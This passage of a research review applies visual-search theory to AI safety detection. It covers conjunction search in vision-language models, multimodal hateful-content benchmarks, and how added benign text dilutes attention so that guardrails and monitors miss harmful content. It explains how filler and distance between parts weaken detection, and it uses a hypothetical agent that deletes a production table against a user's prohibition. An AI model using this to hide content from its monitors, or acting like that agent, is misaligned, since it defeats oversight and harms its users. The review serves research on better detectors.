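The analysis rules out using the slope as a test, but a single peak does not prove a single mechanism. Two overlapping distributions can add up to one peak. The shape also depends on which tasks a laboratory runs, and almost half of these sessions were conjunction searches.

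Target-absent slopes were also more than twice the target-present slopes on average, and the ratio depended on the task even when the present slopes were equal. For present slopes between 15 and 60 milliseconds per item, the ratio averaged 2.1 for conjunctions and 2.6 for searches such as a T among Ls, whereas one-by-one checking predicts 2 for both. Wolfe noted that no model of the time, including his own, produced this pattern.

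### How noise could make conjunctions harder

Guided Search keeps the idea that attention checks items serially. Miguel Eckstein proposed in 1998 that conjunction search may not need serial checking. In his model, each item evokes one noisy response for each dimension. Suppose the target is a tilted, high-contrast ellipse, half of the distractors are upright and high-contrast, and half are tilted and low-contrast. The observer averages each item's two responses into one score, then applies the max rule to the scores.

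Averaging makes the target harder to distinguish. Let a feature that matches the target raise the response on its dimension by μ, and let the noise on each dimension have standard deviation σ. With only one relevant dimension, *d′* = μ/σ. In the conjunction display, the target matches on both dimensions, so its average score is μ. Each distractor matches on one, so its average score is μ/2. The difference is μ/2. Averaging two independent responses also reduces the noise, to σ/√2. The sensitivity for telling the target from either distractor is therefore

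(μ/2) / (σ/√2) = *d′*/√2

The observer must use both dimensions, but only one is informative for each distractor, and the other adds noise. This lowers *d′* by the same amount at every set size, so the model has no capacity limit, but the lower *d′* makes each added distractor more damaging.

Eckstein and colleagues extended this in 2000 to displays with more dimensions. If the observer combines *f* dimensions and each distractor differs from the target on *r* of them, the effective sensitivity is

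*d′* × *r*/√*f*

In a triple conjunction, the target might be a large, upright, high-contrast ellipse, and each distractor might share only one of these three features with it. Then *f* = 3 and *r* = 2, so the effective sensitivity is 2*d′*/√3, or about 1.15*d′*. This search should therefore be easier than an ordinary conjunction search and slightly easier than a feature search. The table shows the predicted share of correct answers when an observer must choose which of two displays contains the target and each feature alone has a *d′* of 3.

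| Search | Effective *d′* | 1 item per display | 11 items | 31 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 3.00 | 98% | 92% | 86% |
| Conjunction | 2.12 | 93% | 78% | 71% |
| Triple conjunction | 3.46 | 99% | 96% | 92% |

Wolfe, Cave and Franzel had already found that set size affects search times less for triple conjunctions than for ordinary ones. This finding, which the original feature integration theory did not predict, was one of their reasons for developing Guided Search. In that model, triple conjunctions are easier because each distractor differs from the target in two ways, which provides more information to guide attention. The finding therefore fits both Guided Search, which has a serial stage, and the noise model, which does not.

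If each distractor differs from the target on only one of the three dimensions, *r* is 1 and sensitivity drops to 0.58*d′*, below the 0.71*d′* of an ordinary conjunction. Wolfe and his co-authors found that people searched about as slowly in this case as they did for ordinary conjunctions. The number of features combined therefore matters less than how many of them each distractor shares with the target.

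### Testing the two accounts with brief displays

Eckstein tested his account with displays that lasted only a tenth of a second, too short for people to move their eyes. Each display showed a ring of 12 ellipses, with black boxes marking the ones that could be the target. Changing the number of boxes changed the set size without crowding the items or moving them further from the centre of vision. Observers saw two displays in succession and chose the one with the target. Eckstein first tested the contrast and orientation differences separately, adjusting each so that observers were right about 95% of the time with 12 items. He then used the same differences in the conjunction displays, with 4, 6 or 12 items.

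He compared the noise model with a strictly serial one, in which an observer processes *k* items perfectly before the display disappears and guesses if the target was not among them. The chance of a correct answer for *n* items, when *n* is larger than *k*, is then

*k*/*n* + (1 − *k*/*n*)/2

The serial model fitted best with *k* = 4 for all three observers, which predicts perfect accuracy for 4 items and 67% for 12. A noise model with a *d′* of 3.5 for each feature, about what Eckstein estimated, predicts a smaller decline, from 90% to 84%. The observers made more errors with 4 items than the serial model predicted, and fewer with 12. Eckstein could reject the serial model for all three observers, while the noise model fitted the feature and conjunction results together with only two adjustable parameters.

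He also tried a hybrid model that combined noise with a serial stage. For two observers, it fitted best when *k* was 12, so the serial stage had no effect. For the third, the best value was 11, but the fit was not significantly better than with noise alone. If people had been checking items one at a time, they would have needed to take 9 milliseconds or less per item. The slopes in Treisman and Gelade's experiment imply about 60 milliseconds per item.

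This is strong evidence against one simple serial model in one task. It is weaker evidence for a general account of conjunction search, because the study tested only three observers, including Eckstein, and one pair of dimensions. Eckstein noted that Guided Search might also fit the data, and that set size had a larger effect than expected from noise in some harder tasks, including letter search and tasks that involve memory.

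In the 2000 study, Eckstein and colleagues analysed conjunction and two-feature searches by another three observers, with 2 or 8 items. They again rejected the serial model for all three. The noise model could explain two observers' results in all conditions at once, but not the third's. It was also unclear how people combine the two dimensions, because a rule that judges each item by its weaker feature did about as well as averaging.

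### Conjunction search in vision-language models

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, images with 4 to 50 distractors. The models always detected a green circle among red ones. They were about 90% accurate at detecting a green L among red Ls and green Ts when there were five objects, but their accuracy dropped substantially as more were added.

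Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem. If a network uses the same internal resources to represent every object's colour and shape, the representations can interfere, and the network can match a colour with the wrong shape. The search results alone don't establish this, since the noise model also predicts a decline for conjunctions. A second experiment gives better evidence. The models described scenes with varying numbers of three-object sets that could cause such errors. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to wrongly report a yellow X. The models made more errors when a scene contained more of these sets.

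Newer models do much better. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether an image contained a red T, either among only black Ts (feature search) or among red Ls and black Ts (conjunction search). Each image had 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and there were 25 images for each combination of set size, condition and answer. Every model was perfect in the feature search. The table shows accuracy in the conjunction search with 32 letters.

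| Model | Correct, 32-letter conjunctions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Half of the images contained no target, and the models almost never raised false alarms. GPT-4o got half of the answers right, so it must have said "no" nearly every time and missed almost all of the 25 targets. Wick compares this to people who give up in a crowded display and answer "absent". The misses could also come from a threshold that was far too strict, or from a failure to extract the evidence. The accuracy figures don't distinguish these explanations.

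Noise alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Suppose a model follows the max rule and is right 90% of the time with 5 items, roughly as GPT-4o was in Campbell and colleagues' experiment. If its threshold is well placed for each set size, it should still be right 82% of the time with 32 items. A fixed threshold would lead to more false alarms, not more misses. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images, but GPT-4o must have had another problem with its threshold or its evidence.

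The two strongest models get 49 of 50 images right, so their accuracy reveals little about whether the added letters hurt performance. Any such effect has to be found with another measure.

### Reasoning tokens as a measure of effort

Wick counted the tokens that a model uses for reasoning as a substitute for response time. This number is not fixed in advance, so it might rise with difficulty as people's response times do. For comparison, Wick took the response times from an earlier data set of 75,910 human trials.

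GPT-5.5 used about the same number of tokens for feature searches of any size. In conjunction searches, it used 5.0 more tokens for each added letter when the target was present, or about 140 more with 32 letters than with 4. The prompt contained no instruction to put more effort into larger displays. A control experiment with blurred images suggested that it did not use most of these tokens to make out small letters.

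People took 9.2 milliseconds longer for each additional item when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern, using 5.0 more tokens for each additional item when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. Wick suggests that the model does not check the whole display before answering "no", or that it uses extra tokens to locate and justify a target it has found.

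In the same study, GPT-5.5 also had to find a black T among black Ls. Its slope was 12.5 tokens per item without a target and 3.8 with one. People's slopes are also steeper without a target, but by a smaller ratio. The reversal in the first task is therefore not a general feature of how GPT-5.5 searches. It may depend on colour, which was a clue only in that task.

Token counts are also not comparable across models. Claude Opus 4.8, which decides for itself whether to reason, used only three or four tokens per trial in the search for a T among Ls and was right every time. But using few tokens did not always mean that it found a task easy. When there was no tilted bar among vertical ones, it correctly answered "no" in only 51 of 100 images, again with hardly any reasoning. GPT-5.5 got all 100 right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to confirm that there was no vertical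 bar among tilted ones. The same difficulty appeared as errors in Opus and as extra tokens in GPT-5.5, so detecting it in both models required measuring both accuracy and token use.

The number of tokens also reflects how a developer trained a model to reason and how much the model tends to write. Response time has a similar weakness in people, who can trade speed for accuracy, but it at least uses the same unit for everyone.

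### People and models on the same images

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by giving the same images to 1,250 people and three models. They tested nine kinds of search, each in two and three dimensions. The target was a solid yellow square in two dimensions and a yellow cube in three, among 4 to 256 objects. To test what a model can do in a single pass, the researchers used small Google models available in August 2025 and had them answer without reasoning.

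The searches that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Across the 18 combinations of search and dimension, the rank correlation between their error rates was 0.82. The correlation between people's response times and the models' error rates was 0.91. When the target had a unique colour, the models made errors on fewer than 5% of images at every set size. In the harder conjunction searches, their error rate reached 40 to 50%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

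But a high correlation is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. If a yellow cube looks much like its distractors, any system will have trouble telling them apart, however it works. Zhang and colleagues make this point and report several differences that the correlation obscures.

Adding a third kind of distractor affected people and the models differently. In the basic conjunction search, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. A variant added blue circles, which made the display more varied but left fewer yellow objects. With 128 objects, a person who looks only at yellow ones has 65 to check in the basic version and 43 in the variant. People found the variant easier, as Guided Search would predict. The models found it harder, which suggests that they did not narrow the search by colour. In this case, Duncan and Humphreys's second rule, that more varied distractors make search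 harder, described the models better than it described people.

People and the models also made different kinds of errors. People were slower but more accurate when the target was absent. In the hardest displays, the models tended to give the same answer to nearly everything, and that answer depended on the task. With 256 objects in the basic conjunction search, they missed at most 9% of targets but raised false alarms on more than half of the images without a target. When some of the distractors were yellow cubes with a textured surface, they missed up to 79% of the targets in the three-dimensional scenes and almost never raised a false alarm. Adding objects seemed to lower the threshold for reporting a target in one task and raise it in the other. Similarly, guardrails flagged less as inputs grew, while some monitors flagged more.

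Zhang and colleagues see a parallel between these biases and the reversed slopes in Wick's study, but it is a loose one. The biases are errors made by small models that could not reason, while the slopes describe token use in a model that was almost always right. People and models differed more clearly in how a target's position affected them. People were better at finding targets near the centre of the screen, where they had been looking when the image appeared, while the models did about equally well everywhere.

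### From images to text

These experiments show that vision-language models can reproduce the best-known pattern in human visual search without searching as people do. Eckstein calculated how much noise alone would lower people's accuracy, but none of the studies of models did this. The capacity limits that Campbell and colleagues infer from the models' falling accuracy are therefore one of several possible explanations.

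Text detection is even less like human visual search than a vision-language model's search is. Vision-language models usually divide an image into patches, which can lose fine detail, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as one source of errors with small objects. A text guardrail receives every token of its input, so it cannot lose the details of a harmful sentence in this way. It also has no equivalent of a glance at a fixed spot. If a guardrail misses a harmful sentence among 30,000 harmless words, much as a person might miss a green T among 30 letters, the similarity is not evidence that the causes are the same.

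The research on people is more useful as a source of experiments. Duncan and Humphreys's first rule predicts that filler will do more damage when it resembles the harmful text. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that guardrails missed more harmful text among conversations than among code. The second rule predicts that varied filler will do more damage than uniform filler. Researchers could test this by surrounding a harmful passage with either many different harmless passages or copies of one, keeping the length and the average similarity to the harmful text the same. They would also need to test harmless texts in both kinds of filler to compare *d′*.

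Reasoning tokens could be a useful measure for monitors. If a monitor misses more in a 500,000-token transcript than in a 50,000-token one but reasons for about as long over both, it may be failing to examine the added material. If its reasoning grows with the transcript and it still misses more, there is probably another cause. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are a reason to record accuracy alongside the token count, since a low count can mean either that the case was easy or that the model did not look closely.

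Binding may matter for text too. Kristjánsson and Egeth mention experiments in which people whose attention was overloaded miscombined the meanings of words, much as they miscombine colours and shapes. In most of the guardrail tests described so far, the harmful passage was harmful on its own, which makes the task closer to feature search. A text whose parts are each harmless but harmful in combination would be a closer equivalent of the green T.

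## Harm that lies only in a combination

A harmful input contains a conjunction target if its harm depends on combining two parts that each also occur in harmless inputs. Call the parts *a* and *b*, and let *a*′ and *b*′ be ordinary replacements. The combination (*a*, *b*) is harmful, but (*a*′, *b*), (*a*, *b*′) and (*a*′, *b*′) are all harmless. A green T among brown Ts and green Xs has the same structure, because some of the other letters share its color and others share its shape.

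One can test for this kind of harm by replacing each part in turn with something ordinary while keeping the rest of the original input. The harm is conjunctive if each replacement removes it.

Whether harm lies only in a combination depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are single words, almost any harmful sentence is harmful only in combination, since even "kill" is harmless in "kill the process". For long inputs, sensible parts are units such as passages, instructions, actions or images, which a detector has to pick out from benign material.

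Conjunctive harm depends on parts appearing together, so deleting either part removes it. Implicit harm, which a text conveys without stating it openly, is different because a single implicit sentence can be harmful by itself. Merely subtle harm is also different. It is like a slightly tilted line among vertical ones, which is hard to see but can be identified by its orientation alone, so looking for it is still feature search. Harm can also be spread over many passages, as when someone sends fifty mildly insulting messages, but deleting one of them leaves the harassment intact.

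### Four cases

A slur is the clearest example of a feature, because one word is enough to identify it. But if the operator's policy allows people to quote a slur to condemn it, the harm depends on both the word and the attitude of the person using it.

A veiled insult, such as a remark that some group should stay where it belongs, is implicit because it contains no giveaway word. But the sentence is usually insulting whatever surrounds it, so if the parts are passages, it is a single feature too.

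A meme can be harmful even when its caption and image are each harmless on their own. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), Kiela, Firooz and colleagues give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today" over a photo of a skunk. The same caption is pleasant over a photo of roses, and the same photo is harmless with a plain statement about how skunks smell.

An agent's action can also be harmful only because of an earlier instruction. Suppose a user tells an agent not to change the production database, and 200 steps later the agent deletes a table from it. Many harmless sessions contain either the instruction or the deletion, but the two together are a violation. Unlike the parts of a meme, the instruction and the deletion may be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart.

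In some of the monitor tests described earlier, the harm lay only in a combination. A payment to an email address with one wrong letter is suspicious only when compared with the correct address, and exchanging an item for the wrong variant is an error only because the customer requested a different one. A forbidden transfer split into several small payments is a mixed case, since the harm is spread over the payments but also depends on the rule against the total.

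### Memes with one part changed

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook designed the Hateful Memes dataset to defeat models that read only the caption or only the image. They began with memes from public social media groups and removed any that contained slurs, which they call "unimodal by definition". Annotators then rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photos and rated them for hatefulness. For each hateful meme, they tried to create "benign confounders" by changing the image or the caption just enough to make it harmless.

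The dataset has 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40% are hateful only through the combination of image and caption, and 10% are hateful through one of these alone, nearly always the caption. Another 20% are harmless memes with a changed caption, 20% are harmless memes with a changed image, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

With this design, a classifier that uses only the caption or only the image can't get every meme right, but it could still do better than guessing. A rule that uses only captions could in principle score 80%, because it would be wrong only about the memes with a changed image, which share their captions with hateful ones. In practice, the caption-only model scored 62.8% and the better of two image-only models scored 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

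The best model that used both the caption and the image scored 69.5% in 2020, while trained but non-expert annotators scored 84.7%. Later models have nearly closed this gap, but only with special training. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on explanations of what the caption, the image and the two together conveyed, using background from Wikipedia. They then trained it on the labels, and finally on the memes it was least sure about. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on the same dataset without extra training.

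| Reader of Hateful Memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators, 2020 | 84.7% |
| Best model, 2020 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on labels only | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained in three stages | 83.5% |

After the three-stage training, many of the remaining errors were on memes that never name the group they attack. One such meme mocked people with intellectual disabilities by placing a nonsensical caption over a photo of a person.

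High scores on Hateful Memes do not carry over to all new memes. Bhaskar and colleagues made 5,000 memes that combine 25 rhetorical devices with 10 target groups. A Qwen3-VL-8B model trained on Hateful Memes scored 74.8% on that dataset but 54.8% on the new memes, where always answering "hateful" would have scored 66.7%. Some of the new memes use distorted fonts or coded text, so not all of the errors come from a failure to combine the parts. After the researchers used only 500 of the new memes to adjust the model's internal states, it scored 77.8% on the rest.

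General models from early 2026 were not clearly better at judging memes. The best of them in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, scored 78.8% on 354 memes from HarMeme, a different collection.

### Safe text with a safe image

Other benchmarks use ordinary requests to an AI model instead of memes. *MSTS* (2025) has 400 prompts whose unsafe meaning becomes clear only when the text and image are read together. Some open models responded safely by accident because they had not understood the prompt, so a safe response is weak evidence that a model has detected a harmful combination.

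In *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), people rated the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. One example pairs a photo of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Models classified about 90% of inputs correctly when both the image and the text were unsafe, but only about 20 to 55% when each was safe alone and the combination was unsafe. Guessing among the three labels would score 33%.

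The two groups of inputs differ in content and probably in how obvious the harm is, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining parts. But the models also tended to label an input unsafe whenever either part was unsafe, even if the whole was only borderline. This resembles a max rule, which scores an input by its most harmful part and so would never flag an input whose two parts each look safe.

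In 34% of the errors on combinations, the models had classified the image and the text correctly when given each one separately. Misreading the image or the text cannot explain these errors, though it may explain many of the others. *EviSafe* (2026) found a similar gap across eleven models. On average, they scored about 71 for finding the relevant evidence in text and 71 for finding it in images, but 44 for identifying how the two were related.

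Part of the difficulty comes from the threshold for calling an input unsafe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 pairs of inputs that differed in the image. The models correctly answered a question about what they saw for 48 to 51 pairs, but gave the right safety verdicts for both images in only 15 to 28. Their scores still ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.83.

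If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal spread, those AUCs correspond to a *d′* of about 1.0 to 1.35. A well-placed threshold would then correctly classify 70 to 75% of single inputs and, if errors within a pair were independent, both members of about 29 to 34 pairs. A better threshold would help, but limited sensitivity would still cause many errors.

Newer models do better, although it's unclear how much of their success comes from combining the parts. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) examined MSSBench, a benchmark whose chat section pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe scene. For example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 88.4% of the cases correctly, with a hit rate of 82.5% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7% (*d′* of about 2.5).

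The unsafe images in that section also tend to be larger. A rule that labels an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels scored 82.3%, matching or beating the other six commercial models in the study. Barrios and Barrios released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which this rule does no better than chance. Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on that set.

Removing the size cue does not make the task a strict conjunction. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found that each of the 578 MSSBench images they checked appears with several requests but always has the same label. For example, standing on a railway track is dangerous whatever the person asks about. Probes without access to the request still achieved an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 on MSSBench images held out from training. A model could therefore do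 well by recognising dangerous scenes, which would be feature search.

### Explicit and implicit harm in longer inputs

In text, the closest available comparison is between explicit and implicit harm. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models detected explicit harm better than implicit harm in 1,500-token lists in which a quarter of the content was harmful, but they compared the two only at that length. When they lengthened or diluted the lists, they mixed the two types, so the published results do not show whether added text reduced detection of implicit harm more than detection of explicit harm. The datasets label each harmful sentence by type, so the researchers could calculate this from their existing outputs.

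Even then, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the models were worse at detecting implicit harm in single sentences. On the offensive-language collection, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences, Qwen2.5-7B caught 86.6% of explicit cases and 59.1% of implicit ones. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from the share of sentences it flagged, was about 31% in both tests. Its sensitivity (*d′*) was therefore 1.6 for explicit harm and 0.7 for implicit harm. That difference alone could make detection of the two kinds decline at different rates.

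Implicit harm is also an imperfect stand-in for harm that lies only in a combination, because the whole insult is usually in one sentence and a detector doesn't need to connect it with anything elsewhere in the list. Some implicit sentences may also contain a stock phrase that a detector could use as a single cue.

### Why added text should hurt conjunctions more

If the pattern from visual search carries over, adding benign text should reduce detection more for harm that lies only in a combination of passages than for a single harmful passage, even when a detector finds both equally easy without benign text around them.

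The targets must be equally difficult for this comparison to work. In Eckstein's noise model, conjunctions are harder because combining two features lowers *d′* by a factor of √2. If single-feature and conjunction targets have the same *d′*, the model predicts the same decline for both. Feature integration theory still predicts a steeper decline for the conjunction, so finding one would suggest that combining parts makes detection harder in some way beyond this loss of sensitivity.

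Researchers would have to match difficulty using harmless inputs that each contain one of the two parts. In the database example, these would include sessions with a permitted deletion and sessions where the agent obeys the prohibition. Otherwise a detector could succeed by flagging every deletion. The filler also needs to contain harmless deletions and prohibitions, because a deletion command would stand out in encyclopedia text and the task would become feature search.

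Distance between the parts can also make the decline steeper, even for a detector with no capacity limit. If any two of *n* passages could form the harmful pair, the detector has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check. The table extends the earlier max-rule example (*d′* = 2, false-alarm rate of 7%) to pairs.

| Passages | Candidates, harm in one passage | Hits | Candidates, harm in a pair | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
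| 8 | 8 | 39% | 28 | 26% |
| 32 | 32 | 25% | 496 | 11% |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect because they treat the pairs as independent, although many share a passage. The number of pairs also depends on the task. If a transcript contains only one prohibition, the detector has to compare it with each action, so the number of pairs grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

None of the studies described so far varies both the amount of benign material and whether the harm lies only in a combination. Campbell and colleagues varied both set size and type of search, but they used coloured shapes, and their models were already worse at conjunction searches when there were five objects. The cross-modal safety benchmarks usually present one image with one request and add no filler. The monitor studies include errors that depend on earlier information, but do not compare them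 with equally detectable actions that are harmful by themselves. The prediction of a steeper decline is therefore untested for harmful content.

### Could a model learn a combination as one feature?

One objection is that a transformer language model may learn a single feature for a combination that it sees often in training. It might then recognize a request to mix two household cleaners that release toxic gas together through one feature, even though each product is ordinary. In that case, added text should affect detection of the request no more than it affects detection of a slur.

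Zhang, Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They built 600 groups of four inputs by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with a request to act and a request for a description. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe, so a rule that uses only the scene or only the request can rank the unsafe input first in at most half of the groups. They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, and these ranked the unsafe input first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B.

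A model could produce this result without having a feature for the combination. Suppose it gives one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act. The unsafe input, which has both, then scores 2, and the other three score 1, 1 and 0. To test how well a probe could do without joint processing, the researchers had each model process the image and the request separately, then gave a probe both sets of numbers. The probe still ranked the unsafe input first in 93.0% of groups for Qwen and 85.9% for SmolVLM2. Processing the parts together therefore added only 2.8 and 7.1 percentage points.

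The requests for descriptions also came from just eight templates, so the probes may have relied partly on their wording.

Adding up points works here because each input has one scene and one request. In a long transcript, a hazard in one passage and an unrelated action in another would also score 2. A detector that combined them would raise a false alarm, the textual equivalent of an illusory conjunction. Testing whether a model has learned the combination or just adds up its parts requires filler that contains both parts in unrelated places.

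The objection is most plausible for combinations that are common in training data and whose parts appear close together. It is less plausible for a prohibition that a user has just invented, because the model may never have seen that instruction with that action and would have to connect the two within the input. Researchers should test familiar and new combinations separately. A steeper decline in detection for new combinations alone would support the idea that the model had learned the familiar ones as features.

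## How added text draws attention weight away from harmful text

Because an attention head's weights add up to one, any text added to an input takes weight from the text already there. A harmful passage that makes up most of a head's weighted average in a short text may contribute almost nothing to that average in a long one. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect inside six guardrails, then changed the attention weights to see whether detection recovered.

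### The harmful passage's share

Suppose an input contains *m* harmful tokens and *N* benign ones. A head gives every benign token the score *s* and every harmful token the higher score *s* + *g*, where *g* is the harmful text's score advantage. A token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the harmful tokens contribute *m*e^(*s* + *g*) to the total and the benign ones *N*e^*s*. The factor e^*s* cancels, and the harmful text's share of the weight is

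share = *m*e^*g* / (*m*e^*g* + *N*)

With *g* = 3, each harmful token gets as much weight as 20 benign ones. Fifty harmful tokens get 80% of the weight among 250 benign tokens, but only 3% among 32,000. To get 50% in the longer text, they would need as much total weight as the benign tokens, which requires *g* = ln(32,000/50), or about 6.5.

| Score advantage *g* | Share among 250 benign tokens | Share among 32,000 |
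|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 80% | 3% |
| 6.5 | 99% | 51% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 97% |

If the harmful text has no advantage, its share of attention nearly halves each time the amount of text doubles. With an advantage of 10, the added text barely changes the share. To keep the share constant, *g* must increase by ln 2, or about 0.7, each time *N* doubles.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a more general version. If at least *k* distractors score within Δ of a target token, the target's weight cannot exceed 1/(1 + *k*e^(−Δ)). They also planted a one-line bug in a code repository and an error in a bank's transaction log, and tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on finding them. Accuracy fell sharply as the models were given more of the surrounding material. Letting the models reason first helped with short inputs but hardly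 at all with long ones.

Their explanation is that a reasoning token also gets its information through attention, so it can pass on little about a target it gives little weight. This may not apply to every monitor. A specific question in the reasoning, such as whether any command sent data outside the company, might give the harmful action a larger score advantage than the general instruction did. That would fit the finding in *Classifier context rot* that more reasoning usually helped.

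### Benign text that scores almost as high

Real benign tokens have different scores, and the exponential gives the highest ones most of the weight. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, using the heads that attended most strongly to the passage containing the answer to a question. That passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic. On average, one token of related text took as much weight as 340 tokens of filler.

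If a tenth of the distractor text is related, that tenth takes about 97% of the attention weight that goes to distractors. Accuracy followed a similar pattern. In one test with 128,000 tokens, replacing the first tenth of the filler with related passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

Advantages of this size would explain why neutral text did so little harm in Liu's retrieval task. In the formula, 50 target tokens among 32,000 others keep 63% to 97% of the attention weight if their advantage is 7 to 10, but only 1% to 3% if it is 2 to 3.

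Liu also recorded how much weight the eight most relevant attention heads gave the hidden sentence. Over 126,473 trials on five small models, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right answer fell, while the logarithm of text length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, the drop in probability stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then grew steeply. But in texts that gave no competing value for the item asked about, where the drops were small, the weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

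If attention also explains why encyclopedia text made guardrails miss so much harm, the guardrails' attention heads must give harmful text a much smaller advantage than the heads in Liu's study gave the hidden sentence. This is plausible because the wording of a harmful passage matches a guardrail's instructions less closely.

The variety of the filler may also matter. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) distinguishes the weight distractors take because there are many of them from the weight they take because an occasional one scores unusually high. In Park's model, distractors with positively correlated scores take less weight in total than the same number with uncorrelated scores. Varied filler should therefore take more weight from harmful text than uniform filler of the same length, consistent with what Duncan and Humphreys found for people.

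### Ranking first with almost no weight

An attention head can give a token the highest score in the input and still give it very little weight. Suppose 32,000 benign tokens have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one harmful token scores 5 above their mean. The harmful token will have the highest score about 99% of the time, but its weight will be only about 0.3%, because the benign tokens' small weights add up.

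The theory of attention in long inputs sets a stricter requirement than the theory of visual search, because a target must keep its share of the attention weight as well as outrank the distractors. Ghaffari and colleagues derived that a target needs an advantage that grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*) to outrank *n* independent distractors. Keeping its share of the weight against them requires an advantage that grows as ln *n*.

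Developers can compensate for this loss of attention weight by multiplying all attention scores by a factor that grows with input length. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in a simplified model that the factor should grow as log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. With a smaller factor, the tokens' representations all become alike, and with a larger one, each token attends only to itself. Other analyses gave √(log *n*) or (log *n*)². In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) argue that these answers differ because the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also concludes that the factor depends on how the competing scores are distributed. A correction that suits bland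 filler may therefore be wrong for a transcript full of suspicious-looking commands.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed the gap between rank and weight in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to name which of the documents in its input answers a query. As the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000 (about a million tokens), the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only 36%, so material from the wrong documents had replaced the right document's contribution. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 19%.

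Multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to log *N*, where *N* is now the number of documents, raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Restricting the later layers to the 256 most promising documents raised it to 18.8%.

These repairs were large, but the study's comparison system, a conventional search model, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range. That model scores each document separately, so its documents never compete for attention weight. It got worse because a larger collection contains more wrong documents that look right, the same noise effect found in visual search. Most of the decline would probably have occurred even if attention had worked perfectly.

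### Attention, margin and verdict in six guardrails

Chen and colleagues traced the failure on harmful inputs from SafetyNIAH in three steps. A guardrail computes its verdict at the last token of its input, so they first measured how much attention weight this token gave to the harmful text, to the filler and to everything else, such as the instructions. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the weight on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guardrail. The weight on the filler rose, and the weight on everything else usually fell slightly.

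The second step was a fall in the margin, which is the model's score for the label "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The average margin shrank in all six guardrails. The third step occurs when the margin drops below zero and the guardrail labels the harmful input "safe".

When the input consisted of repeated copies of the harmful text, the attention weight on harmful text rose with input length, and the margin stayed steady or grew slightly in most of the guardrails.

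The researchers then checked whether the three measures varied together across 48 combinations of six guardrails and eight lengths. All three decline with length, so they would be correlated even if they had nothing else in common. A partial correlation removes the part of that relationship that length explains.

| Pair of measures | Correlation | With length controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
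| Margin and hit rate | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and hit rate | 0.73 | 0.56 |

### Why attention fell only three- to fivefold

The inputs grew 128-fold. If every token had received the same attention weight, the harmful text's share would have fallen by about as much. It fell far less because some heads favour harmful text. In the earlier example, where a head gives harmful text a score advantage of 5.3, the harmful text's share of that head's weight would fall by a factor of four, from 98% to 24%.

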